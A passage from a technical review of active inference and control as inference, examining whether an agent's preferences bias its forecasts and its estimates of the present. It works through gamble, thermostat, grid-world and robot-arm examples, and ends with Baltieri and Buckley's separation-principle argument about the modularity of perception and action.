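The third test used six domains from a 2011 planning competition. Value belief propagation clearly beat the most sophisticated earlier planner in the two domains with appreciable randomness and was competitive in the four that were nearly deterministic.

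These experiments support the claim that the type of inference matters more as the world becomes more random. They are weaker evidence about optimism because each of the 5,000 random problems had a single all-or-nothing reward, so none offered a choice between a small, safe reward and a large, unlikely one.

### Why the new entropy term is not enough

The planning entropy does not cure optimism by itself. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues define the value of the best policy as:

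(1/λ) × max ln E[exp(λR)]

R is the total reward, the maximum is over policies, and λ sets how risk-seeking the agent is. At λ = 1, the gamble is again worth 2.76. Planning inference gives no bonus for spreading probability over actions, so the agent always takes the gamble, whereas under marginal inference it takes the gamble 68% of the time.

Making λ small corrects this optimism. The objective penalises any departure from the true dynamics by the state divergence divided by λ. As λ approaches zero, the penalty for even a slight departure becomes too large, and the agent goes back to maximising ordinary expected reward. In the gamble, the safe act becomes the better choice once λ drops below about 0.68.

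The planning entropy still matters here. In marginal inference, shrinking λ also shrinks the rewards relative to the entropy bonus for actions, so the agent ends up choosing at random. Planning inference has no such bonus, so the agent can stay decisive as λ goes to zero. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues used a λ close to zero in the competition domains. They also show that Levine's remedy and a vanishing λ lead to the same solution, as long as one keeps a separate bonus for random action.

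### The corrections that active inference needs

Plans in active inference are just as vulnerable to a biased forecast. An agent with the preference prior p̃(o) ∝ exp(r) that scores the two acts by expected free energy, using the true 10% chance of winning, gambles 24% of the time. Without the expected information gain, it would gamble 18% of the time. If it used the wishful 94% as its forecast instead of the true 10%, it would gamble 95% of the time.

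An agent can avoid optimistic inference by making its forecast before it scores its plans. The problem arises when researchers combine both steps in a single variational inference, because the inference can then adjust the forecast too. Nuijten identifies this as a known problem for such methods and points to the 2024 entropy term as the solution.

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, combine that term with the epistemic priors described in the previous section. They start from the ordinary free energy of a model that includes the agent's preferences, and they add two sets of entropies for each time step:

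- Planning correction: + H[q(a|s)]
- Epistemic corrections: − H[q(next state|s,a)] − H[q(o|s)] + 2H[q(o|s,θ)]

θ stands for unknown features of the environment, such as where the hazards are. The agent minimises the total, so a plus sign marks a penalty and a minus sign a bonus. The planning correction penalises uncertainty about what to do. In the epistemic corrections, the first term is a bonus for a wide range of possible next states. One of the two copies of H[q(o|s,θ)] is the familiar penalty for ambiguity. The other copy combines with − H[q(o|s)] to give a bonus for *novelty*, the information that the agent expects to gain about θ.

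Nuijten and colleagues argue that planning by expected free energy needs both the epistemic corrections and the planning correction. Without the epistemic corrections, the agent has no reason to gather information. If it has only those, it infers a joint distribution over actions and events, which can rely on lucky events that no policy could bring about.

The second half of this argument is convincing, but the first half overstates what the planning correction does. Their objective still puts only a finite penalty on departing from the true dynamics. With preferences proportional to exp(r), adding the planning correction produces the λ = 1 case above, and the agent takes the gamble every time while believing that it has a 94% chance of winning. Adding the epistemic corrections raises the gamble's apparent value further, to 3.14, and the agent then believes that it has an 80% chance of winning.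 So the agent also needs weaker preferences or fixed dynamics.

### Three grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues compared five planners in three environments, running 1,000 episodes for each combination. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses slippery ice with hidden holes and can switch on a scan that makes all its later readings almost perfect. In RockSample, it can check whether rocks are good or bad before sampling them, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among pits and a monster, and a scan makes its readings more accurate for only one step.

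| Planner | Frozen Lake (success) | RockSample (average reward) | Wumpus World (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and next-state bonus | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier epistemic-prior method, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The largest differences come from information-seeking. In Frozen Lake, scanning improves all later observations, so a planner that only penalizes ambiguity will learn to scan. In RockSample, checking a rock gives a single noisy reading, which is valuable only for what it reveals about that rock. Sampling an unchecked rock loses reward on average, so planners without the novelty term went straight to the exit. The full planner checked the rocks and retrieved 98.7% of the good ones.

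The results are much less informative about optimism. Every planner except the first includes the planning correction, so only the comparison between the first two rows tests it. The correction had no effect in RockSample, and the small improvement in Frozen Lake is within the margin of error. In Wumpus World it raised success by about four percentage points. No planner had the epistemic corrections without the planning correction, so the results don't show whether an information-seeking agent needs both.

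Nuijten and de Vries (2026) come closer to making that comparison in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*. They extended the knob experiment by hiding which of two locations was the goal and adding a cue that revealed it. Planners with no drive for information did not seek out the cue. Others visited it but could not use it reliably, because they could not make later actions depend on later states. An agent with both the drive and this ability solved the maze, and its objective contained the epistemic priors but no planning correction.

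That doesn't make the planning correction unnecessary in general, because success in this maze depends little on luck. With the knob at its highest setting, the agent's moves always work. The cue sends it to a random location, but it can reach the goal from every possible location, so being too optimistic about where it will land does no harm. A maze with an attractive option that rarely succeeds would be a better test.

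### Keeping preferences out of the forecast

An active inference planner can also directly prevent optimism from distorting its forecast. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* does this with "form constraints", which require the agent's beliefs about the current state, the transitions and the observations to match its generative model's predictions during planning. Only the policy is left to infer, as in Levine's remedy.

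Under these constraints, the free energy reduces to expected reward plus a term that keeps the policy close to its prior. An agent that isn't required to gather information therefore gambles 18% of the time. Giving information gain a weight of 1 turns the objective into expected free energy, and the agent then gambles 24% of the time. This equivalence held in a maze where the agent could visit a cue before choosing an arm. Over 200 trials, the constrained planner and a standard expected-free-energy planner assigned the same probabilities to their plans, to within rounding error.

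The two formalisms represent goals differently, but both need to keep an agent's goals from changing its predictions of how the world will respond to its actions. Otherwise, in a world with chance events, the agent can go badly wrong. Taken literally, Millidge and colleagues' claim that active inference has no unbiased predictive model implies that an active inference agent would take the gamble.

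Goals can still shape what the agent expects *itself* to do. Before planning, the agent in the example was equally likely to choose either act and could expect to earn 1.25. After planning with fixed dynamics, it expects to choose the safe act 82% of the time and to earn 1.73. Its preferences have raised its forecast, and the new forecast is accurate because the agent controls which act it chooses, though not whether the gamble pays off.

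## Whether preferences distort the estimate of the present

Every forecast starts from an estimate of the present, so an agent that misjudges its current situation will plan badly even if it treats chance correctly. Whether preferences distort this estimate depends on which version of active inference the agent uses. In the continuous-time version, the agent tracks smoothly varying quantities, such as a temperature or a joint angle, and continually corrects them. In the discrete-time version, used in the examples so far, the agent chooses between plans over a series of separate steps.

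### A goal as a prior on the current state

According to *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, the basic phenomenon that the free energy principle is meant to explain is homeostasis, the ability to keep variables such as blood sugar within a preferred range. Suppose that an agent prefers a temperature of 37°C and senses 15°C. In continuous time, its preference is a prior over the *current* temperature, centred on 37. If the distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), free energy is, apart from constants:

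F = ½ [ Πₒ(o − μ)² + Πₚ(μ − g)² ]

Here o is the sensed temperature, g is the preferred one and μ is the agent's estimate. Πₒ is the precision of the senses and Πₚ is the precision of the prior. Perception chooses the μ that minimises F, which is a weighted average of the reading and the goal:

μ = (o + kg) / (1 + k), where k = Πₚ/Πₒ

Action can't change the goal, but it can move the reading towards the estimate, with a force proportional to the remaining sensory error, μ − o.

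| Ratio of prior to sensory precision (k) | Estimate (°C) | Error that drives action (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | 26 | 11 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 16.5 |
| 9 | 34.8 | 19.8 |

In the top row the agent perceives its temperature correctly, so it does not act. In the other rows it overestimates its temperature, senses a lower one, and warms itself until the two match. With k = 1, a reading of 26 gives an estimate of 31.5. The estimate becomes correct only when the agent reaches its goal of 37.

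*Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2021) describes two extremes for a robot arm. If the pull towards the goal is zero, the controller only filters its sensor readings and never acts. If the pull is infinite, it becomes a PID controller, a standard industrial device that responds to the gap between a reading and a set point. The agent's estimate is then just its goal, and it has no separate estimate of the arm's actual state. Values in between are a compromise between estimation and control.

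The compromise is less strict than the table suggests, because the strength of the action also depends on a gain that the designer can set. With k = 0.1, the estimate is 17 and the error is only 2, but a gain ten times as high would produce about as much heating as in the bottom row. So a designer can make the misperception small, though not zero, and still get strong action.

Some earlier simulations use the same set-up. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) provides code for a "Bayesian thermostat" whose senses and prior have equal variances, as in the second row. The code leaves action off for the first quarter of the run, so the agent can change only its estimates during that time.

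### The complaint from robotics

In *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents*, Lanillos, Meo and colleagues (2021) survey the theory's use in robots and list this bias as an open problem. They write that a robot's belief does not accurately represent its actual state unless the robot is already at its target. They also suggest that a robot might need much less data if it combines a simple model with actions that make the world conform to that model.

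*Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* describes a simulated two-joint arm that was moving one joint towards −0.2 radians when an obstacle stopped it. The sensor read −0.355, but the controller's belief settled at −0.304, about a third of the way from the reading to the goal, so it continued to overestimate how far the joint had moved. With equal variances one would expect the belief to settle halfway, but the arm's believed speed also enters the estimate.

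The bias also affects how well a robot can judge its own sensors. A robot can learn how noisy they are from the average squared distance between its readings and its estimates, but if the estimates are biased towards the goal, this distance includes the bias as well as the noise. Lanillos and colleagues report an experiment in which the learned variances were far higher than the true sensor noise. The bias can also make a working sensor look broken. Baioumy and colleagues plotted the sensory error of an arm moving between three targets, and the error jumped whenever the target changed, although no sensor was faulty. In the temperature example with k = 1, raising the preferred temperature from 37 to 39 would increase the error from 11 to 12 without any change in the skin or the room, so a sensitive fault detector would raise a false alarm.

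Lanillos and colleagues propose fixing this by including the action in the generative model. Baioumy and colleagues had already built such a controller (the two papers share several authors). Their model has an explicit action, u, and the goal appears only in the distribution p(u|s), which describes what the agent does in each state. The prior over the state is now a prediction from the agent's last estimate. Accurate perception therefore no longer prevents action. If the agent last estimated 15 degrees and now senses 15, its estimate is 15 whatever the precisions are, and it acts on the full gap of 22 degrees.

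*Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* compares the two controllers on 100 simulated reaching tasks, with and without a random collision that blocked the arm for one to three seconds:

| Controller | Error in estimated position (radians) | Overshoot | Settling time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, free path | 0.042 | 0.1% | 3.70 |
| Unbiased, free path | 0.0004 | 8.4% | 5.15 |
| Biased, collision | 0.170 | 43.9% | 5.04 |
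| Unbiased, collision | 0.0005 | 11.7% | 5.86 |

The unbiased controller estimated the arm's position about a hundred times more accurately than the biased one when the path was free, and over three hundred times more accurately after a collision. But with a free path the biased controller reached the target faster and with less overshoot, so its inaccurate estimate did not hurt its performance there. After collisions it overshot by a large amount, partly because it keeps adding force for as long as an error remains, and a blocked arm leaves the error in place. The unbiased controller's design allows a cap on the part of the command that accumulates.

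"Unbiased" here means free of preference bias. The new controller predicts the next position by assuming that each joint keeps its current speed, which is wrong whenever the arm accelerates. A better model of the arm would reduce this ordinary error without changing the goal. The paper concludes that the preference bias comes from how researchers built the older controller, and that active inference doesn't require it. The argument that movement depends on *sensory attenuation*, a temporary reduction in the precision of one's senses, applies to that older design.

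### Preferences that only score plans

The discrete-time version usually stores the agent's model in four arrays of probabilities. The third column gives their contents for an agent that is either cold or warm and can switch on a heater or wait.

| Array | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A (likelihood) | How probable each observation is in each state | The agent's sensation matches its temperature 90% of the time |
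| B (transition) | How probable each next state is, given the current state and the action | Heating makes the agent warm 90% of the time; waiting changes nothing |
| C (preference) | How strongly the agent prefers each observation | Feeling warm 95%, feeling cold 5% |
| D (initial state) | How probable each starting state is | Cold 50%, warm 50% |

The notation varies between papers. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, for instance, capital C is a prior over the paths that the agent can take, and lower-case c stands for its preferences. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, fill in the preference array using the exponential rule that earlier turned rewards into a preference prior, but with each outcome's utility in place of its reward. Only differences in utility matter, and a reward is another observation that the agent may or may not like.

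Parr and Friston (2018), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, set out the standard rule for estimating a state that the agent has already reached. For a given plan π:

q(sₜ|π) ∝ exp( ln p(oₜ|sₜ) + E[ln p(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,π)] + E[ln p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,π)] )

The first term compares the state with the observation, using A. The second compares it with the previous state, using B (or D at the start), and the third compares it with the next state, again using B. The third term lets the agent revise an earlier estimate when later observations come in. C doesn't appear anywhere. If the agent in the example feels cold at the start, it puts the probability of being cold at 90%, however much it wants to be warm.

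The agent's preferences, C, matter when it compares plans by expected free energy. It prefers to feel warm with probability 0.95. If it waits, it expects to feel warm with probability 0.18, a KL divergence of 1.99 from that preference. If it heats, the probability is 0.82 and the divergence is 0.11. The ambiguity is the same for both plans, so the agent heats with probability 0.87. With a flat C, its estimate of the present would be the same, but it would heat with probability 0.5.

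Preferences over states need not bias the estimate either. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) defines preferences over states but uses them only to score plans. An agent can therefore hold two distributions over the same states, one for where it is and one for where it would like to be. The second biases the estimate only if it enters the equation for the estimate.

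Other presentations make similar divisions. *Active inference and learning* describes a scheme that "separates the problems of optimising action and perception". *A formal model of interpersonal inference* describes beliefs about outcomes as "not motivationally neutral", but attaches the preference to the state at the time of the outcome, after the agent has made its choices.

If C cannot make an agent misjudge its circumstances, a modeller of an optimistic person has to put the optimism somewhere else. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* adds it in D, as a hidden state representing the belief that one lives in an environment where good things happen. Its example is an angler who expects to catch a fish in a polluted river where all the fish have died. This false belief about the present comes from D rather than C. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues,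 2013) instead presents an optimism bias as a natural consequence of choosing actions that bring attainable states closer to desired ones. Optimism about one's own future can arise that way.

### Averaging over plans

An agent that has not settled on a plan can average its beliefs over all the candidate plans, weighting each by its probability. Preferences influence these weights, so they could indirectly affect the agent's beliefs about the world.

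This does little harm to estimates of the future because, as in the gamble, the agent controls which plan it carries out. In the heater example, the weighted forecast gives a 0.79 probability of being warm at the next step, which is accurate if the agent heats 87% of the time.

Averaging doesn't affect the estimate of the present either, so long as the agent knows what it has done, because every plan it is still considering contains the same past actions and implies the same current state. But Torresan and colleagues study "action-unaware" agents, which have to infer their own past actions from what they observe. Suppose the agent in the example has acted, has no record of what it did, and feels cold again. With the weights above, it puts the probability of being warm now at 0.30. If it had no preferences and so considered both plans equally likely, that probability would be 0.10.

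An estimate of 0.30 is correct for an agent that heats on 87% of occasions and then forgets whether it did, even though it looks like wishful thinking. The agent's preferences really did make heating more likely. The estimate would be biased only if the weights overstated how often the agent had carried out its preferred plans. That could happen in agents like these, because at every step they recalculate the probabilities of whole plans using the expected free energy of the steps still ahead. If a plan's remaining steps have low expected free energy, the plan becomes more probable. Its past actions then also become more probable, even though the agent chose them using earlier probabilities. Clear observations would quickly correct the mistake, but ambiguous ones might not.

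### Generalised free energy

Parr and Friston propose a more direct way for preferences to enter. They treat future observations as hidden variables that the agent hasn't seen yet and put the preference prior inside the generative model as a prior over them. The agent then minimises a single *generalised free energy* for perception and planning. For each future step, it is:

KL[q(s|π) || predicted states] + KL[q(o|π) || p̃(o)] + ambiguity

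The first term is the state divergence, the penalty for departing from the transition model's predictions, and the last two are the expected free energy. As in optimistic inference, the agent can lower the total by shifting its forecast towards what it prefers, as long as this reduces the expected free energy by more than it increases the penalty. Parr and Friston call the result an "optimistic distortion" of beliefs about the future.

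The preference prior is flat for observations that the agent has already received, so it affects the estimate of the present only indirectly. The estimation rule contains a term that compares each state with the one after it. If the estimate of the later state has shifted towards the preferred outcome, this term shifts the estimate of the earlier one in the same direction. Parr and Friston acknowledge that a preference about one moment distorts the agent's beliefs about every step "reaching back to the present".

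The heater example shows how large the effect can be. If the agent waits, its temperature doesn't change, so it needs only one belief for both the present and the next step. The standard version keeps the probability of warmth at 10%, while minimising the generalised free energy raises it to 52%.

| | Standard version | Generalised free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being warm now, if it waits | 10% | 52% |
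| Probability of being warm now, if it heats | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of being warm next, if it heats | 90% | 96% |
| Probability that it chooses to heat | 87% | 78% |

This is a preference bias. If the agent's preference for feeling warm rose from 95% to 99%, the same evidence would lead it to estimate a 71% probability that it is already warm. The distortion disappears for the heating plan only because the heater makes the agent equally likely to end up warm whether it starts warm or cold.

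Parr and Friston tested their proposal in a T-shaped maze. A reward was in the left or right arm, and a cue in a third location showed which. The agent could make two moves and could not leave the left or right arm once it had entered. Agents using the standard and generalised versions behaved almost identically, going to the cue first and then to the reward, but they started with different beliefs. The standard agent expected to visit the cue and stay there, while the generalised agent expected to visit the cue and then end up in one of the arms that might hold the reward. The generalised agent's "distorted" forecast was therefore more accurate, since the agent did go on to one of those arms.

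However, the maze is a mild test. The agent always saw exactly where it was, so it could not misjudge its location. It could have been wrong about which arm held the reward, but the maze is symmetrical, so any belief that "the reward is on the left if I go left" would tend to cancel against its mirror image when the agent averaged over plans. A better test would use unreliable observations and give the agent a preference about the present state of the world.

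### Why not just believe that the goal is met?

The *wishful-thinking objection* is that an agent that can lower its free energy by changing either its beliefs or the world would just believe it already has what it wants, because changing the world takes effort.

In continuous-time models, the usual reply is that the senses keep preferences from distorting the estimate. Suppose an agent prefers a temperature of 37 and both precisions are 1. If it senses 15 and believes 15, its free energy is 242. Changing its belief to 26 lowers this to 121, the minimum it can reach without acting. Only action can bring it down to zero, so the agent does have a reason to act, but its preference has already pulled its belief 11 degrees above what it senses. If the heater is broken, the agent will keep believing 26 indefinitely.

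The reply also works only if the agent keeps trusting its senses. Suppose the agent has a perfect thermometer and a broken heater, and learns its sensory variance from the squared error as described above. Starting from variances of 1, it finds an error of 11 and concludes that its thermometer is very unreliable. It then gives the reading less weight, which moves its estimate closer to 37 and increases the error. The process settles at a sensory variance of about 482 and an estimate of 36.95, so the agent believes it is warm when it is cold.

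The reverse of wishful thinking would be resignation, in which the agent lowers its free energy by giving up the goal. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* suggests why organisms don't do this. Preferences tied to survival, such as being full rather than starving, are probably hardwired, so experience can't revise them and the organism has to change its observations instead. But a hardwired prior makes the wishful-thinking problem worse in the continuous version, because the agent can then lower its free energy only by acting or by changing its estimate.

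The standard discrete version has a much better answer, because in it the agent gains nothing by deceiving itself. Believing that it is warm when it feels cold would raise the free energy of its estimate, and its preferences cannot offset this because they are not part of that calculation. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* describes goals as prior beliefs about scenarios "that lie ahead" and depend on the agent's own choices, whereas perception is about the world as it is. But perception and planning then minimise different quantities, a split that Gottwald and Braun criticise.

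Generalised free energy removes the split and brings the objection back. Parr and Friston reply that the agent is penalised for distorting a belief, so it favours plans that lead to preferred outcomes without much distortion. In the example this mostly works. Leaving out ambiguity, which is equal for both plans, waiting scores 1.34 even after the agent's preferences have shifted its belief to 52%, and heating scores 0.07 (lower is better). But without the wishful belief waiting would score 1.99, and the agent would heat 87% of the time instead of 78%. If the agent knew the heater was broken, waiting would be the only plan left, and the agent would settle on the 52% belief.

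The objection that preferences distort the estimate of the present applies to continuous active inference with a goal prior, and partly to generalised free energy. It does not apply to standard discrete active inference or the unbiased robot controller, because both keep preferences out of that estimate.

### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

Even when preferences don't enter the estimate, how a designer specifies them affects what the agent does and learns. Torresan and colleagues varied whether preferences were hard or soft and whether they were shaped or unshaped. *Hard* preferences put nearly all the probability on one state, while *soft* preferences spread it over states according to their distance from the goal. *Shaped* preferences specify a different target for each time step, leading the agent along a path, while *unshaped* preferences specify only the final goal.

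The agents started in the top-left corner of a 3 × 3 grid, with the goal in the bottom-right corner. Each of the four kinds had ten agents, and each agent ran for 200 episodes of five steps. They could see their location but had to learn what their actions did. Of the 256 possible plans, six led to the goal.

| Preferences | Success at reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | 100% of agents in every episode from the eighth onwards |
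| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, unshaped | Slower still, with a sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes |
| Hard, unshaped | Similar, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

Shaped agents did better because they had been given the route. They tended to settle on one successful plan and repeat it. Unshaped agents made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes and learned more about how their actions worked. Torresan and colleagues suggest this might help if a route became blocked.

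The unshaped agents also oddly favoured plans they hardly knew. Suppose an agent's preferences give the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A confident forecast of the goal square diverges from these preferences by 0.08, and a confident forecast of any other square by 4.61. If the agent has no idea where it will be, the divergence is only 1.91, because a flat forecast gives the goal square some probability. A familiar, successful route passes through three other squares first, so its total over four steps is 13.9. A plan the agent has never tried has a total of 7.6, which is better because it is lower, even if the plan leads nowhere near the goal.

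Torresan and colleagues found that this made some failing plans more probable than successful ones. The agents often reached the goal anyway, because they chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that included it at that step. Combining shaping with hard preferences avoids the problem, since the familiar route then matches the target at every step. Softer preferences reduce it. The effect resembles optimism, but it comes from how the divergence scores the agent's ignorance. The agent isn't wrong about where it is, and its forecast accurately reflects what it doesn't know.

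We can't tell from the study whether preferences distort perception under uncertainty, because its agents saw their location directly. It does show that preferences affect which parts of the world an agent visits, and therefore which parts of its model it gets right.

### Both versions in one agent

A single model can combine the continuous and discrete versions. Lanillos and colleagues describe a model of eye movements that chooses where to look by expected free energy, then carries out the movement by reducing prediction errors in continuous time. *Embodied decisions as active inference* combines them in a similar way for reaching movements. The agent infers which choice is correct and uses this to generate predictions about the hand, which the model converts into a continuous motor plan. Such an agent could judge without bias which target is correct while its estimate of its hand's position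 is biased towards that target. To find preference bias in a person, an experimenter would therefore have to ask about the position of the hand as well as the choice of target.

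## The separation of perception from action

The unbiased robot controller first estimates where its arm is, then uses that estimate and the goal to choose a command. Cognitive scientists have long disputed whether minds also work this way. Millidge and colleagues think that control as inference fits this separation of perception from action, but that active inference does not. Manuel Baltieri and Christopher Buckley give the most detailed argument that active inference rules out the separation. They base it on a theorem from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with regulating systems such as rockets and chemical plants.

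### Modules and the classical sandwich

In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that perceptual and motor systems are *modules*, separate components at the edges of the mind. Modules are defined by *information encapsulation*, meaning that a module has little access to what the rest of the mind knows or wants, and the rest of the mind has little access to the module's workings. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. If perception is encapsulated from desires too, hunger can't make an animal see food that isn't there.

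The philosopher Susan Hurley called this picture the "classical sandwich". Perception and action are the slices of bread, and cognition is the filling between them. Enactive and embodied theories reject it because an agent interacts with its environment quickly and continuously.

In *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory*, Baltieri and Buckley (2018) argue that a system with feedback from the environment can still fit the "classical sandwich" model, in which cognition sits between separate perception and action. A controller can respond to its surroundings many times a second and still have one part that estimates their state and another that acts. They propose the separation principle as a more precise test of whether perception and action are separate.

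### The separation principle

The *separation principle* applies to a controller that can't observe the state of a system directly. Under certain conditions, an engineer can design the best estimator without considering the goal, design the best controller as if the state were known, and connect the two with no loss of performance. Baltieri and Buckley list five conditions:

- *Linear dynamics*: the next state and the observations are weighted sums of the current state, the action and noise.
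- *Gaussian noise*: the random disturbances follow a bell curve.
- *Known covariances*: the estimator knows how large the disturbances are and how they are correlated.
- *Quadratic cost*: the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target and the square of the effort.
- *Known inputs*: the estimator knows every force acting on the system, including those that the controller applies.

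Engineers call the resulting design LQG, for linear-quadratic-Gaussian. Its estimator is a *Kalman filter*, which predicts the next state and then moves that prediction part of the way toward the new reading. Its controller is a *linear regulator*, which acts in proportion to the estimated distance from the target.

Suppose an agent wants to stay at 37°C. Its temperature drifts at random with a variance of 1 per step, and its thermometer has a noise variance of 2. In the long run, the best filter moves its prediction halfway to the thermometer reading. If the square of the heating is penalized twice as much as the square of the distance from the target, the best regulator removes half of the estimated gap at each step. So an agent that predicts 20°C and reads 26°C estimates 23°C and heats itself by 7°C.

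If the thermometer's noise variance rises to 6, the filter should correct its estimate by only a third of the prediction error. The regulator should still remove half of the gap, because it does not depend on the sensor noise. If heating instead becomes three times as expensive, the regulator should remove only a third of the gap, and the filter should not change, because it does not depend on the cost of heating.

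The filter does need a copy of the regulator's commands. Neuroscientists call it an *efference copy* when a motor command is copied to the perceptual system. After the agent heats itself by 7 degrees, the filter uses this copy to predict 30. Without it, the filter would predict 23 again, receive a reading of about 30 and estimate 26.5. The regulator would then heat too much, and the temperature would overshoot to about 39.5 before settling.

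The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) proves the theorem by splitting the expected cost into two parts. One is a squared difference between the agent's action and the action the regulator would choose if the estimate were true, and the agent can make this zero. The other comes from uncertainty about the state, and no action affects it. The agent can therefore act as though its estimate were correct, a property called *certainty equivalence*.

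In *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) report that much of the early literature assumed that actions can't affect the uncertainty, without ruling out that a nonlinear controller might extract extra information from the data. They prove the separation principle for controllers whose feedback equations have a unique solution for every possible course of the noise. The proof also covers some non-Gaussian noise, including sudden jumps, as long as the estimator computes the true average of the state given the data. Baltieri and Buckley describe the principle as giving necessary and sufficient conditions, but according to this result, Gaussian noise is not necessary.

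### The argument from efference copy

Baltieri and Buckley's 2018 argument has four premises:

1. Perception and action are modules only if they are informationally encapsulated.
2. The separation principle is a mathematical statement of this encapsulation.
3. The separation principle requires an efference copy.
4. Active inference has no efference copy.

They conclude that perception and action are not modular in active inference.

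The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Living things and their environments are nonlinear, and it is doubtful that organisms track the covariances of the noise around them. But Baltieri and Buckley accept that the first four conditions could hold approximately, so perception and action might be approximately separable. They deny that the fifth could hold approximately, because a copy of the motor command is "either present or not, with no room for approximation".

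The fourth premise describes the continuous-time version of active inference. In this version, the brain predicts the sensations that a movement would produce, including *proprioception*, the sense of the body's own position and motion. Simple reflexes then move the body until the sensations match the predictions, so the brain does not compute motor commands and send them to the muscles. Baltieri and Buckley acknowledge that neuroscientists have known for decades that signals flow from motor to sensory areas. The content of these signals is still disputed.

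By Fodor's criterion, the missing efference copy in the second premise should make perception more encapsulated. An efference copy carries information from action to perception, so removing it leaves the perceptual system with less information from the rest of the mind. A goal prior on the current state is a much clearer violation of encapsulation, because it lets desires change what the agent perceives. This preference bias would therefore support Baltieri and Buckley's conclusion better than the missing copy does.

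The claim that there is no room for approximation also looks wrong, because an efference copy can be noisy, late or incomplete and still improve the estimate. Suppose the regulator heats by 7 degrees but the copy indicates 6. The filter predicts 29, reads 30 and estimates 29.5, an error of half a degree. With no copy, the error was 3.5 degrees. The error shrinks gradually as the copy improves, with no sudden change when the copy becomes perfect.

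An architecture can keep perception and action separate without an efference copy. The controller in *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* is a classical sandwich of this kind. Its estimator receives no motor command, yet it tracked the arm accurately even during collisions.

The separation principle gives the conditions under which separately designed parts are optimal together. If those conditions fail, a separate design may perform worse than the best integrated one, but an engineer could still build it and evolution could still produce it. The principle therefore doesn't settle whether a brain is organised into separate systems for perception and action. The earlier test for preference bias could help investigate this, by feeding a hungry animal and checking whether its estimates change.

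### The sliding block

In *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) compared the two designs in simulation. An agent with noisy sensors had to push a 1 kg block along a frictionless surface and bring it to rest at a target. They ran each design from five random combinations of starting position and velocity.

The LQG controller had an accurate model of the block and information about the forces it applied. It tracked position and velocity closely and stopped the block at the target from all five starts. Baltieri and Buckley then added an outside force that was missing from the controller's model. The estimates became inaccurate, and the block approached the target but then moved away. The controller slowed the block but could not bring it back.

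The active inference agent had a false model of the block, in which an imaginary spring pulled the block towards the target and an imaginary damper slowed it down. The model left out the agent's own pushes. The agent predicted the sensations that the spring and damper would cause, and acted to reduce the difference between these and its actual sensations. Its estimates of position and velocity were very inaccurate throughout, but it still brought the block to the target from every starting position and held it there when the outside force was applied.

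The simulation is a good counterexample to the idea that an agent must perceive accurately to act well. Baltieri and Buckley go further and describe inaccurate perception as a prerequisite for acting on the world. The unbiased robot controller shows that this isn't true of control in general.

### False belief or integral control?

Baltieri and Buckley attribute the agent's robustness to *integral control*, in which a controller adds up past errors and pushes harder the longer an error lasts. Their agent is equivalent to a PID controller, the industrial device mentioned in the previous section, which responds to the accumulated error, the current error and its rate of change. The sensory error determines how fast the agent's push changes. If a steady outside force moves the block away from the target, the push builds up until it cancels the force and the block returns to the target.

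The two designs also had different sensory inputs. The LQG controller sensed only position and velocity, while the active inference agent also sensed acceleration. In a controller of this kind, the acceleration signal supplies the term for the error's rate of change.

The temperature example helps separate the false belief from the integral control. Suppose a draught unknown to the agent cools it by 2 degrees at every step. The standard controller settles at 31 degrees but estimates its temperature at 33, because its filter keeps predicting the heating's full effect. Its estimate is wrong and it misses its target, much like the LQG controller under the outside force.

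The same filter can also have a *disturbance model*, which treats the draught as one more hidden state. Whenever the reading is lower than predicted, the filter slightly raises its estimate of the draught, and the regulator adds enough heat to compensate. The running total of prediction errors acts as integral control, so the agent settles at 37 and, on average, estimates both its temperature and the draught correctly.

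Integral control is also possible without the false belief. With equal precisions, the sensory error of the agent with a goal prior is half the gap between its reading and 37. The agent uses its false belief to compute that gap, but a controller with no estimate of the temperature could add up half the gap directly and would issue the same commands as the agent once the agent's estimate had settled.

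Baltieri and Buckley anticipate this objection, arguing that a Kalman filter can't estimate unknown inputs and that learning about a new force may take too long in a fast-changing environment. The filter they simulated does have the first problem, but a designer can avoid it by adding the force to the filter's model, at least if the force changes slowly. Avoiding the delay is a real advantage of integral control, which is simple enough that the bacterium *E. coli* appears to use it when it adapts to chemicals in its surroundings. But integral control has this advantage whether or not the agent holds a false belief.

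The robot experiments fit this reading. *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* reports that in simulated reaching tasks with a free path, the biased controller finished 0.00003 radians from the target on average, compared with 0.0058 for the unbiased one. The paper attributes the smaller error to the biased controller's strong integral action, and notes that tuning the unbiased controller's integral term could remove its remaining error faster.

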